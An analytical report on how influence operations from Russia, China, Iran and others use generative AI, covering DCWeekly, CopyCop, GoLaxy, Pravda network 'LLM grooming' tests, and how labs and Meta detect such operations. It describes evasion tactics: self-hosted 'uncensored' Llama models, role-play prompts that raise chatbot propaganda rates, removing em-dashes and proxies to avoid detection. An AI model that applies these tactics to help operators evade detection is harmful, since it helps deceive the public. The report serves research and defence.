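Microsoft gives a group a name made up of "Storm" and a number while it works out who is behind it. Storm-1679 is its name for a Russian operation that makes fake videos that appear to come from news organisations and other trusted institutions. Other researchers consider it the same as Operation Overload, the campaign in which Google later found the suspected voice cloning.

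Microsoft's June 2024 report, *How Russia is trying to disrupt the 2024 Paris Olympic Games*, described how the operators changed their methods. In 2023, they released a feature-length fake documentary called *Olympics Has Fallen*, which attacked the leaders of the International Olympic Committee. They presented it as a Netflix production and used AI to imitate Tom Cruise's voice for the narration. They also invented favourable reviews from well-known newspapers.

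The operators then turned to short clips that looked like television news. One copied the style of Euronews and claimed that Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorism. Another impersonated France 24 and claimed that people had returned 24% of Olympic tickets because they feared attacks. A clip like this needs only stock footage, a logo and a caption, so it is much cheaper to make than a documentary, and the operators can make another as soon as the news changes.

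In an April 2024 report on interference in the American election, Microsoft wrote that content enhanced with AI had been more influential than content made entirely by AI. It also thought that AI audio had more effect than AI video. For example, a real clip with a false voice-over would do better than a wholly synthetic video of a politician. By August 2024, Microsoft was reporting that many operators had tried AI and then gone back to simple manipulation, such as putting a trusted logo on a false story.

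There are good reasons to expect this. Viewers have seen a president's face and voice many times and may notice if something is slightly off, while a voice-over gives them less to check. Real footage also seems genuine after a quick search, because the search finds the original report. If the video carries a news logo, viewers may trust the outlet and not examine the images at all.

Microsoft drew these conclusions from what operators published, not from an experiment. Operators made far more simple forgeries than elaborate deepfakes, so the most successful item was more likely to be a simple forgery because of numbers alone. The two formats also differed in their topics and in the accounts that spread them. A fairer test would show similar viewers the same false claim in several formats and measure how many believed it.

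The finding is also more than two years old, and synthetic video has improved a lot since. Meta's August 2026 report describes talking-head videos that operators find usable, and viewers who have never seen the supposed speaker have no real face to compare. Google's Operation Overload example from May 2026 still fits Microsoft's conclusion. The operators took an authentic news report featuring a journalist and added a montage with a false voice-over that sounded like the same journalist. The AI content followed real footage that had already given viewers a reason to trust it.

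Storm-1516, another Russian operation that Microsoft tracks, often uses even less AI. Its operators stage videos with actors who pose as witnesses or whistleblowers, then spread them through websites that look like local news outlets. In September 2024, Microsoft attributed a video to Storm-1516 in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run accident. The story appeared on a days-old website made to look like that of a San Francisco television station. Outside researchers have studied such sites in much more detail.

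A video of an actor reading a script has no AI artefacts, so a viewer who has learned to look for odd hands or unnatural blinking will find nothing wrong. The weak points in the Harris story were the invented television station and the lack of any record of the accident, both of which reporters could check without knowing how the operators had made the video.

### Reports from companies that sell protection

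Google and Microsoft both make money from customers worried about threats. Microsoft's security business was bringing in more than $20 billion a year by early 2023. Google's AI threat reports and *The Bear Necessities* include a link for requesting a product demonstration. When Google released another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based product called AI Threat Defense.

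This could explain some of the difference between the summaries and the details, since a summary that describes deepfakes at scale is better advertising than a case study of suspected voice cloning. It is much less likely to explain the findings on influence operations themselves. Google repeatedly reported that it had seen no breakthrough, which a company trying to frighten its customers would be unlikely to do.

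However, Google also has Gemini to protect. It sells access to the model, and a report that operators got nothing new from it reassures the public and regulators. "Breakthrough" is also a demanding standard that Google doesn't define. If an operator produced ten times as many articles with the same staff, Google could still call this a productivity gain, so its conclusion doesn't rule out a fairly large effect on how much operators publish.

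Customer demand may also affect how much the companies write about influence operations. Businesses buy protection against stolen passwords and ransomware, but very few would pay for a count of fake YouTube channels. This may be why Google's AI reports devote pages to malware and a few paragraphs to propaganda.

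## Operations documented by outside researchers and leaks

An AI lab first sees operators when they start using its model, so it rarely knows what they produced before. Researchers had a nearly complete archive of one Russian-linked news site, DCWeekly, from before and after its operators adopted a language model. Outsiders have also obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that offers AI propaganda, and tested whether the Pravda network, a large group of Russian websites, affects chatbots' answers.

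### DCWeekly's switch to GPT-3

DCWeekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and an off-the-shelf design. Its operators used it to launder more than a dozen false stories, publishing them on a site that looked respectable so that other people could cite them. Most were about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023.

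Most of the site's output was ordinary news, which probably served to make it look genuine. At first, the operators copied this news word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September 2023, the articles had new wording but the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories other outlets had published that day. One article from 20 September contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

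Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch as a natural experiment in *Generative propaganda*. They had downloaded the site's posts before the BBC exposed the operation, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new rate with the busier months before the drop, to avoid exaggerating the increase.

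Something else could have changed at the same time, such as the budget or the staff, and the drop just before the switch makes this more likely. It is also slightly surprising that rewriting articles with AI would speed up a site that had been copying and pasting them, since copying is already quick. The operators' use of AI to choose articles may explain more of the increase, because nobody has to read the stories if a model both picks and rewrites them. Some published articles contained leftover scores, including one that gave a Fox News story about the US tax authority 75 points for importance.

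### A wider range of topics

Other leftover notes indicated the slant the operators wanted. One described the tone as cynical about the US government and NATO, and another described the article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump. Before the switch, the operators needed sources that already had roughly the right slant. Afterwards, they could have the model add the slant to a story from a mainstream outlet, or translate Russian state media into English.

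Wack and colleagues tried to measure whether this widened the range of topics. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper describes it as almost double.

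This average is an odd measure of a site's range because it measures how many topics each article mixes, not how many the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each about a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range, since the site began drawing on a mainstream broadcaster and several Russian state outlets.

In a separate test, the researchers scored how strongly articles related to particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators might not have planned this change in topics, since some of it may have come from Fox News.

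### Were the AI articles as persuasive?

For a survey experiment, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed these to American adults and analysed 880 responses. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Reading articles from either period substantially increased agreement compared with not reading them. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The website's credibility was almost identical in both periods.

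This was a good result for the operators, because the survey compared the model's text with articles written by people at established partisan outlets. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of article were equally persuasive, since a survey with only ten articles from each period could miss a modest difference. The survey also measured the effect on people whom the researchers asked to read an article. Hardly anyone may have read the same article on the site, and publishing 2.4 times as many articles doesn't necessarily attract 2.4 times as many readers. The yacht story probably reached more people than thousands of the rewritten news items.

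OpenAI did not publish its first report on influence operations until eight months after the switch. It could in principle have noticed the prompts, which openly stated the slant the operators wanted. But its records would have started with the operators' first prompt, so they could not have shown how much the site published before then or how persuasive the copied articles were. A social media platform would have seen links to the site, many of them shared by real people who believed the stories, but the articles were on a website the operators controlled.

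### CopyCop's own models

Within months of DCWeekly's exposure, the people behind it had launched similar sites that posed as local news outlets in other American cities. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, calls the wider network CopyCop. In a second report, Recorded Future (2024) found that the network had registered 120 new websites in three days in May, most of them about the coming US election, and had invented more than 1,000 author profiles. By early June, the sites' AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media.

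In September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) reported new evidence that CopyCop was running its own language models instead of relying on Western AI services. These models were "uncensored" versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, modified to remove most of their refusals. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* counts more than 300 new sites since early 2025 and treats CopyCop as the operation Microsoft calls Storm-1516.

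The 2025 report also described CopyCop's impact as significant, with high rates of engagement from real users. This is compatible with the 2024 finding because the two concern different material. The posts that did well were targeted stories that pro-Russian influencers promoted. These stories often included deepfakes, long dossiers or fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers. The rewritten news was mostly background, as it had been at DCWeekly. The number of CopyCop's websites or articles is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

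Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of 2026, but the operators may not have lost much by using it, because rewriting a news story is easy for a language model. In the DCWeekly survey, articles rewritten with the even older GPT-3 were about as persuasive as the copied ones. A ban from the latest version of ChatGPT or Claude is therefore only a minor obstacle to this kind of work.

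Because CopyCop hosted the models itself, no lab, including Meta, could have found this use of AI in its records. As a platform, Meta might see links to CopyCop's stories, but its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers fake networks, not influencers who post under their own names. Outsiders could investigate CopyCop by tracing its web domains and hosting, which the operators could not hide as easily as their prompts.

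### The GoLaxy documents

According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to a large set of PDFs in Chinese in April 2025. The documents came from inside GoLaxy. An institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, set up the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Goldstein and a colleague, Brett Benson, revealed the documents in August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted. Vanderbilt later published them online.

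GoLaxy publicly advertises itself as a firm that collects data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In private documents, the company claims that it can also change public opinion on the government's behalf, using a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro that it said could target individual internet users. Goldstein, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes how the firm harvests data, builds detailed profiles of people and then deploys AI propaganda at scale.

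Internal documents can reveal more about a supplier's thinking than most takedown reports do. They can describe the whole product and the customers the company hopes to attract. A lab may see an operator ask for code or comments without learning what product they are for.

The documents are much weaker evidence that the product worked. Companies that want government contracts have good reason to exaggerate. The Turkish firm, for example, told customers that its dashboard for Malaysia was "military-grade". It is not even certain who GoLaxy's customers are. Defense One reported that, according to the researchers, the documents indicated work with senior parts of China's intelligence services, Communist Party and military, but it noted that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write more cautiously in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that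 the firm "claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military".

The researchers also say that GoLaxy launched influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but this claim relies on the company's own account. The evidence of a campaign in the United States is weaker. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that the files suggest covert operations aimed at American politics. But a profile of an American politician could be preparation for a campaign, a sample for a sales pitch or ordinary intelligence gathering. To prove that GoLaxy used its system, someone would have to connect the documents to particular accounts or posts, as OpenAI did when it found the Chinese police user's hashtag on X.

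GoLaxy denied the allegations. Its public description fits part of what the documents contain, because measuring public opinion requires much the same data as targeting people with propaganda. But measuring opinion would not require fake profiles or a system for spreading posts.

Goldstein and Benson argued in their essay that the greatest danger was now propaganda that slips unnoticed into everyday conversations, rather than a flood of falsehoods. They may be right, but this makes the claim about GoLaxy harder to test. If few people notice the system, that could be because it works as advertised, because it doesn't work, or because nobody has used it.

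A Western lab could easily have missed GoLaxy because the company reportedly used DeepSeek, which it could have run on its own machines. A platform might have removed some of the fake profiles without realizing they came from one company's product, especially if each behaved differently.

### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's 33%

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that mostly republish material from pro-Russian Telegram channels and Russian state media, often in translation. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Several research groups think it mainly targets machines rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that so much text could influence language models. Others adopted its term for this, "LLM grooming".

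The articles could affect a chatbot through its training text, where a developer might include them, or through the web searches it runs to answer questions. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, and signs that models had absorbed some of them. This makes it plausible that the articles affect training, but a model trained on a false claim will usually also have been trained on many pages that contradict it.

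There is some evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, the company behind much of Doppelganger, describe a plan to create tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly to affect chatbots' answers. Neither Dougan's remark nor the documents show that the Pravda network was built for this purpose. Its operators could also be trying to attract search traffic or impress a client with large numbers.

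In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first widely cited test of the effect. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Each chatbot gave three answers on each of 15 false stories, for a total of 450. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots debunked the claim in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

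It is unclear how many of the false answers came from Pravda. According to Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. Some of these could still have come from Pravda articles in the training data. But the network copies most of its material, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from a Telegram channel, a state broadcaster or a person who believed it.

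### Manchester and Bern

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used the link to support a false claim.

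They chose three kinds of questions: five from NewsGuard's test, five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked. Separating the kinds shows that the two studies disagree less about links than the headline figures suggest:

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's own test | 450 | 56 | 12.4% |
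| Five NewsGuard questions, asked again | 160 | 14 | 8.8% |
| Five questions about obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The larger disagreement is about how often chatbots endorse the claims. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as endorsements even though they flagged the claim as false. NewsGuard reported debunked answers separately, so this last objection must concern how it classified individual answers. Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the full data.

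Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot asked about an imaginary laboratory in Armenia may find only the Pravda article that invented it. The researchers argue that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they found them only in answers to narrow ones.

This argument is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed chatbots' views of the war in general. It is a weaker reason to choose between the two explanations, because both could be true. The researchers concede that a campaign could exploit data voids, but consider it unlikely here because Pravda translates stories whether or not Western media cover them. That shows the network isn't carefully choosing which voids to fill, but it might not need to, since republishing millions of articles will fill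 many obscure ones anyway.

The study was also small. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers and often gave different answers to the same question. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. A different set of four chatbots could have changed both totals considerably.

### Retests in 2026

NewsGuard returned to the subject in August 2026, this time with NPR. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The 2025 test covered only Pravda's claims, so comparing the two doesn't prove that chatbots have improved.

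How often chatbots repeat propaganda can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The Armenian outlet CivilNet tested four free chatbots on seven false or manipulative narratives about Armenia and collected 504 answers. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) report that neutral questions produced propaganda 7.2% of the time. Questions with a false premise did so only 4.2% of the time, perhaps because the premise led to more cautious answers. When the researchers told the chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, the rate rose to 53.3%.

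The rate averaged about 22% across all three kinds, although a plain question would usually have got a sound answer. NewsGuard's 33% could partly reflect a similar mix. The role-playing result is still useful, but it mainly shows that a propagandist can get a chatbot to write propaganda, and does not show that propaganda on the web has misled the chatbot.

Of the 12 bad answers to neutral questions, 11 concerned a claim that internationally famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. The claim had spread through faked videos of rock musicians. Excluding that claim, only one of 144 answers to neutral questions was bad. This looks like a data void, a topic with little reliable coverage, because newspapers rarely report that a celebrity has not criticised somebody. But in some answers Gemini named artists for whom CivilNet could find no such statement anywhere, so it may have made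 up part of the answer.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Each model repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of its 128 answers.

That figure includes answers that repeated a claim but cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude cited the Russian Defence Ministry but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers. Asked the Volnoye question eight times, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence of a capture and sometimes stated the capture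 as fact.

These rates are high because the group chose subjects on which the models had little other information, so they don't measure how often people run into the problem. They support the view that a data void makes a chatbot vulnerable. The group also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches, which removed the sites from the results almost entirely but did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims. The sample of 34 answers was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the result holds up, the reason may be that other sites carry the same claims.

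The largest test complicates both explanations. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In 34.6% of Russian-language answers, the assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly.

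The citations were also most common on well-documented subjects, which data voids cannot explain. More likely, an assistant searching in Russian finds a lot of Russian state media, whether or not better sources exist. The rate did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so a citation does not mean that the assistant repeated a falsehood. However, the assistants rarely identified a source as state-owned.

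Counting how often chatbots cite the Pravda network could underestimate its influence, because a chatbot that picked up the network's claims from another website would not show Pravda as the source. ISD's *Link by link* found that popular models rarely cite the network but that hundreds of ordinary webpages do. DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First also found links to it on Wikipedia.

A more carefully constructed front may influence chatbots more than a mass of copied articles. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them. All five models cited the foundation favourably at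 least once. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never the public version of ChatGPT. Asking about the foundation's own claims also probably made the models more likely to cite it.

A takedown report would miss any effect the Pravda network has on chatbots because there may be no account to ban. The operators publish on their own websites, so they don't need a social media platform to host the articles, and a chatbot can find them even if the operators have never used the model behind it. The effect appears in answers to ordinary users, whose questions give a lab no reason to investigate. Labs could still measure the effect better than anyone else because they know what people actually ask, whereas outside researchers have to invent their questions.

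## The cases compared: what AI did and what exposed the operation

DCWeekly's operators published an article with a notice that GPT-3 had written it, so any reader could have identified the AI text. Such mistakes are rare in recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 27 case descriptions, the companies never clearly credit an AI artefact with exposing an operation. They credit a tip in a few cases, and in most they don't say what first drew their attention.

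### Twenty-six operations

The table compares 26 operations from six reports published between October 2025 and September 2026. The first nine rows come from OpenAI, the next nine from Anthropic and the last eight from Meta, which also reported on the Burke Institute. "Internal" means the company said it had found the operation itself but did not say what it had noticed.

| Operation and operator | Tasks given to AI | First lead | Other evidence | AI artefacts |
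|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News: Russian marketing company | Posts, video scripts, translation, video prompts | Not stated | Scripts matched videos; same websites as in 2024 | Synthetic newsreader |
| Nine—emdash Line: operators in China | Posts, comments, research | Not stated | Text matched posts; accounts reused older networks' videos | Em-dashes in posts |
| Trolling Stone: Russian speakers and a for-hire user in Pakistan | Articles, translation, comments, work instructions | Not stated | Text matched posts and articles; Page locations | Em-dashes missing from published copy |
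| No Bell: user probably in Russia | Articles, posts, image prompts | Tip from Meta | Text matched articles; Page locations | Em-dashes missing from published copy |
| Fish Food: users linked to Rybar | Posts, comments, translation, videos, proposals | Not stated | Exact text matches | None described |
| "Cyber special operations": user linked to Chinese police | Campaign plan (refused), status reports | Not stated | Hashtag, memes and accounts online | AI labels on four cartoons |
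| Data Center Bandwagon: probably a private Chinese company | Comments, images, login code, work reports | Not stated | Text and images matched posts | None described |
| Tech and Tariffs: operators in China | Comments, cartoons, articles, work reports | Not stated | Text matched posts; accounts reposted each other | None described |
| Burke Institute: operators in Russia | Posts, replies, logos, summaries | OpenAI: AI-generated posts. Meta: tip from OpenAI | Text matched posts; language slip | Synthetic faces and videos |
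| Central African Republic: Politology's local coordinator | Radio scripts, posts, contracts, forged documents | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Investigators identified the people involved | Operator asked for text without AI habits |
| LKM: French advertising agency | Articles, rewritten news | Internal | Shared hosting; near-identical articles within three minutes | Synthetic profile photos |
| Malaysia: Turkish technology company | Software, rewritten news, dossiers | Internal | Company's own documents; domains and servers | None described |
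| Russian state media: four staff or contractors | Articles, translation, captions, scripts | Internal | Text matched published posts | None described |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Plans, manuals, personas, posts | Internal | Users named their employers | None described |
| Bangladesh: one Awami League supporter | Headlines, false stories, image prompts | Internal | Matching videos; custom scripts | None described |
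| People linked to the MEK | Impersonation, profiles, posts, video avatars | Internal | Same instructions in every workspace | Operators hid that avatars were synthetic |
| Kenya: one marketer | Batches of 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI | Same template for politics and retail | Operator asked for human-sounding text |
| UAE: one person linked to officials | Reports, testimony, files on critics | Internal | Standing instructions; near-identical graphics on X | None described |
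| France and Spain: freelancers, probably for Russians | Not stated | Not stated | Accounts from account farms; same ads as other Russian networks | None described |
| Israel: influence-for-hire operation | Automated comments | Internal | Clusters of automated accounts | None described |
| Iran, aimed at Africa | Graphics | Not stated | Accounts commented on the network's own posts | None described |
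| Russia, aimed at Hungary | Website articles | Internal | Operators renamed Pages all at once | None described |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: apparently one expatriate | Website articles | Not stated | Identical posts in quick succession | None described |
| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa | Not stated | Not stated | Overlap with an earlier Russian network | None described |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | Images, videos | Not stated | Accounts boosted the network's own posts | Synthetic characters |
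| Iran, aimed at the United States | Some content, including memes | Internal | Fake American identities behind proxies | None described |

In twelve of the 27 descriptions, the company doesn't say what first led it to the operation. In another ten, it says only that its own investigation or detection systems found the operation. Four cases began with an outside tip. In the remaining one, on the Burke Institute, OpenAI says it started by investigating AI-generated social media posts, but doesn't say why it was looking at them. It may have recognised something in the posts, or it may have started with a suspicious ChatGPT account and then found the account's output online.

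Outsiders therefore don't know what exposed 23 of the 27 operations. The companies have a good reason to withhold this information, since operators presumably read the reports too. But withholding it makes any general claim about how companies catch AI-assisted operations hard to check.

The four tips show how much the companies depend on each other. Meta tipped off OpenAI about No Bell, and OpenAI tipped off Meta about the Burke Institute and Anthropic about the Kenyan marketer. Published reports can also help. After reading Anthropic's 2025 report on the hundred accounts that Claude ran, OpenAI linked them to an operator whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned in 2024 in a case it called "A2Z". Neither lab's records alone would have shown that the operator had moved from one model to the other.

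### The tasks that recur

Posts or comments appear in 13 of the 26 rows, and articles, news stories or scripts in 11. Ten rows mention images, video or prompts for making them. Only four mention translation by name, but that count is too low. Many operators prompted in Russian or Chinese and asked for the result in English, so the model translated their ideas without a separate request.

Eight rows, all from the labs' reports, include internal paperwork such as status reports, manuals, contracts and work instructions. The networks Meta reported may well have produced just as much, but a platform sees only what reaches it. The frequencies in the table therefore partly reflect what each company could see.

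Fewer operators used AI for coding or to control accounts. The main examples are Data Center Bandwagon, the Turkish company, the Israeli network and the people linked to the MEK. Most of the others used AI to produce material and had people or ordinary software run the accounts.

State and commercial operators asked AI for similar content. They differed more in their paperwork and in how they reused their work. State teams produced documents for reporting to superiors or managing staff, such as the police user's status reports and the employment contracts in the Central African Republic. Commercial operators made material they could sell again. The Kenyan marketer used the same template for a minister and for retail brands, and put a link in every fifth post of one retail promotion.

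Detection differs between commercial and state operators. Many of a commercial operator's requests are ordinary marketing, and the others look much like it. State operators often revealed themselves to the lab by naming an institution or using its vocabulary, though this may be typical only of the state teams that labs catch. The division between the two groups isn't clean, since Data Center Bandwagon's operators probably worked for a private company with government clients.

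### How output matching works

Investigators can use three kinds of evidence against an AI-assisted operation: AI artefacts in the content, traditional signals such as shared servers or language slips, and the lab's own records of what a user asked for and received. Only a lab has the records, and output matching is the main way to connect them with the outside world. Labs don't publish their exact procedures, but the examples in their reports suggest roughly these steps:

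1. Investigators start with a user they already suspect and collect the text that the model produced for that user.
2. They choose passages distinctive enough to search for. A paragraph of an article will do, but a comment such as "I totally agree" is useless.
3. They search websites and social media for those passages.
4. They compare the wording and the dates. The model's output has to come first, because the user might have pasted in something that was already online.
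5. They examine the accounts that posted the text, which may lead to further accounts and to posts that the model did not write.

Fish Food is the best example, because six tweets from a single prompt appeared on six different accounts. One matching tweet might be a coincidence or a copy, but six are very unlikely to be. Still, a match only shows where the text came from, not who controls the accounts that posted it.

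Editing makes it harder to match published text to a model's output. Anthropic found a Sputnik Africa post on X that was identical to Claude's text, while headlines at RIA Novosti differed slightly from what Claude had written. Investigators can still recognise a lightly edited headline, but after a full rewrite they may have only the topic and timing to compare.

A lab can use this method only on its own model's output, because it needs a record of that output. OpenAI has no record of what Claude wrote, and nobody but CopyCop has a record of what its modified Llama models wrote. So when OpenAI says that a post did not appear to come from its models, another model may still have written it. For example, another model probably drew most of the cartoons of Sanae Takaichi on Pixiv.

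Output matching can be close to conclusive for a particular text, but it can't be used to tell whether an unknown post is AI-generated. It works like a teacher finding the original of a copied essay. The teacher doesn't need to judge the essay's style, and the comparison works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

In principle, a lab could instead start with a suspicious post and compare it with everything its model had recently written. The lab would have to keep and search many innocent users' conversations, and it would still miss text written by other companies' models. OpenAI may have done something like this when it investigated the Burke Institute, but its description is too brief to tell.

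### Patterns in the prompts

A lab's records are useful even if nothing matches. OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi from a status report, and the reports by Dark Clark's operators were useful in the same way.

Repetition can also expose an operator. LKM always specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article in its prompts. The Bangladeshi operator used a program that requested the same batch every time, whichever Claude account it used. Changing accounts doesn't help an operator much if they send the same unusual request from each new one. Anthropic says it built detection methods around both operators' behaviour after banning them.

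This is behavioural evidence, much like the evidence platforms use, but it comes from prompts instead of posts. OpenAI also says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests. An operator who made varied requests from separate accounts would be harder to find this way.

### Servers, Page locations and bad English

Many of the traditional signals in these cases would have worked as well before generative AI. LKM's operators registered the domains for about 70 supposedly independent news sites within ten weeks and hosted them all on shared infrastructure. This let Anthropic trace the sites to one operator, regardless of how varied or fluent the articles were.

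Some of the signals that can expose an operation are public. Over two days in October 2025, Trolling Stone's operators registered six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. One of them, "El Horizonte", claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook publicly listed its managers as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A reader could have checked this in a minute, though few would think to.

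Language slips appear mainly where operators didn't use a model or didn't check its output. One example is the "Svetofor coalition" on the Burke Institute's website. Another is the description of a Telegram channel called "American Observer", which promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators had asked ChatGPT for the channel's profile picture. The contrast between fluent posts and a clumsy description can also look odd. But operators can easily fix this by having a model write everything, so language slips will probably become less useful for exposing operations.

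Operators can also hide their technical traces without using AI. Meta says the Iranian network aimed at the United States connected only through American and Canadian proxies, so its users appeared to be in those countries. The one aimed at Africa used clean devices so that investigators would find fewer links between accounts. The operators of the network aimed at Azerbaijan kept separate people and devices for each of their brands and held accounts in reserve. Meta found all three networks, but such precautions presumably work at least sometimes, since operators bother to take them.

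### What Meta's statement can prove

Meta says it identified the networks in its August report through "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis". It says these are difficult to hide completely, even with AI, and concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-assisted operations.

The cases support a modest version of this claim. Convincing content alone did not protect networks that used AI to write comments or invent people, because they still left enough other traces for Meta to map and remove them.

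The published cases can't show how often the methods succeed. If Meta caught 20 networks, it would publish the same cases and could make the same statement whether 25 networks had been active or 200, though it would have caught 80% of them in the first situation and 10% in the second. The networks it missed would also tend to be the ones that hid their behaviour best, so a long list of successes would make the methods look better than they are.

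Meta's statement about how it "identified" operations may be true of how it connected the accounts in every case, but it doesn't establish what first made Meta look. Meta had a tip from OpenAI about the Burke Institute. Of the other summaries, three mention an internal investigation and five give no lead.

A fairer test would use networks that someone other than Meta found. Whenever a lab sends a tip, Meta could record whether its own systems had already flagged the accounts, and publish the share. The table contains only two operations that both Meta and OpenAI investigated, far too few to estimate a rate. The test would also leave out operators who run their own models.

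Alternatively, Meta could have a separate team run harmless fake networks, half with human text and half with AI text, without telling its investigators. If the investigators caught both halves equally often, this would be good evidence that AI content doesn't help operators evade detection. A third set of networks could use AI to vary when and how the accounts act. This third test matters more for the future, because AI agents could disguise the behaviour that Meta's methods depend on. Meta says that defenders' current advantage is "likely not indefinite".

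### Removing the em-dashes

Some operators now try to remove the signs of AI from their text. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a scam network, probably in Cambodia, had asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which people online had been discussing for months as a possible sign of AI writing.

No Bell's user sometimes did the same, and asked for the style of a human journalist. At least one article still had em-dashes, which somebody apparently removed by hand before it appeared on a Ghanaian news site. Removing the one after the word "ceasefire" left its sentence garbled. In Trolling Stone, a published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except for the missing em-dashes.

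OpenAI could recognise these edits because it had the originals. A reader in Ghana would have seen only a badly punctuated sentence, which is weak evidence of a Russian influence operation. The edits did not prevent output matching, because the rest of the text stayed the same.

Other operators made broader requests. The operator in the Central African Republic told Claude to avoid formatting typical of AI text, and the Kenyan marketer asked it to make drafts sound more human. Such a request gives a lab reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence by itself because a student or an advertising copywriter might ask for the same thing.

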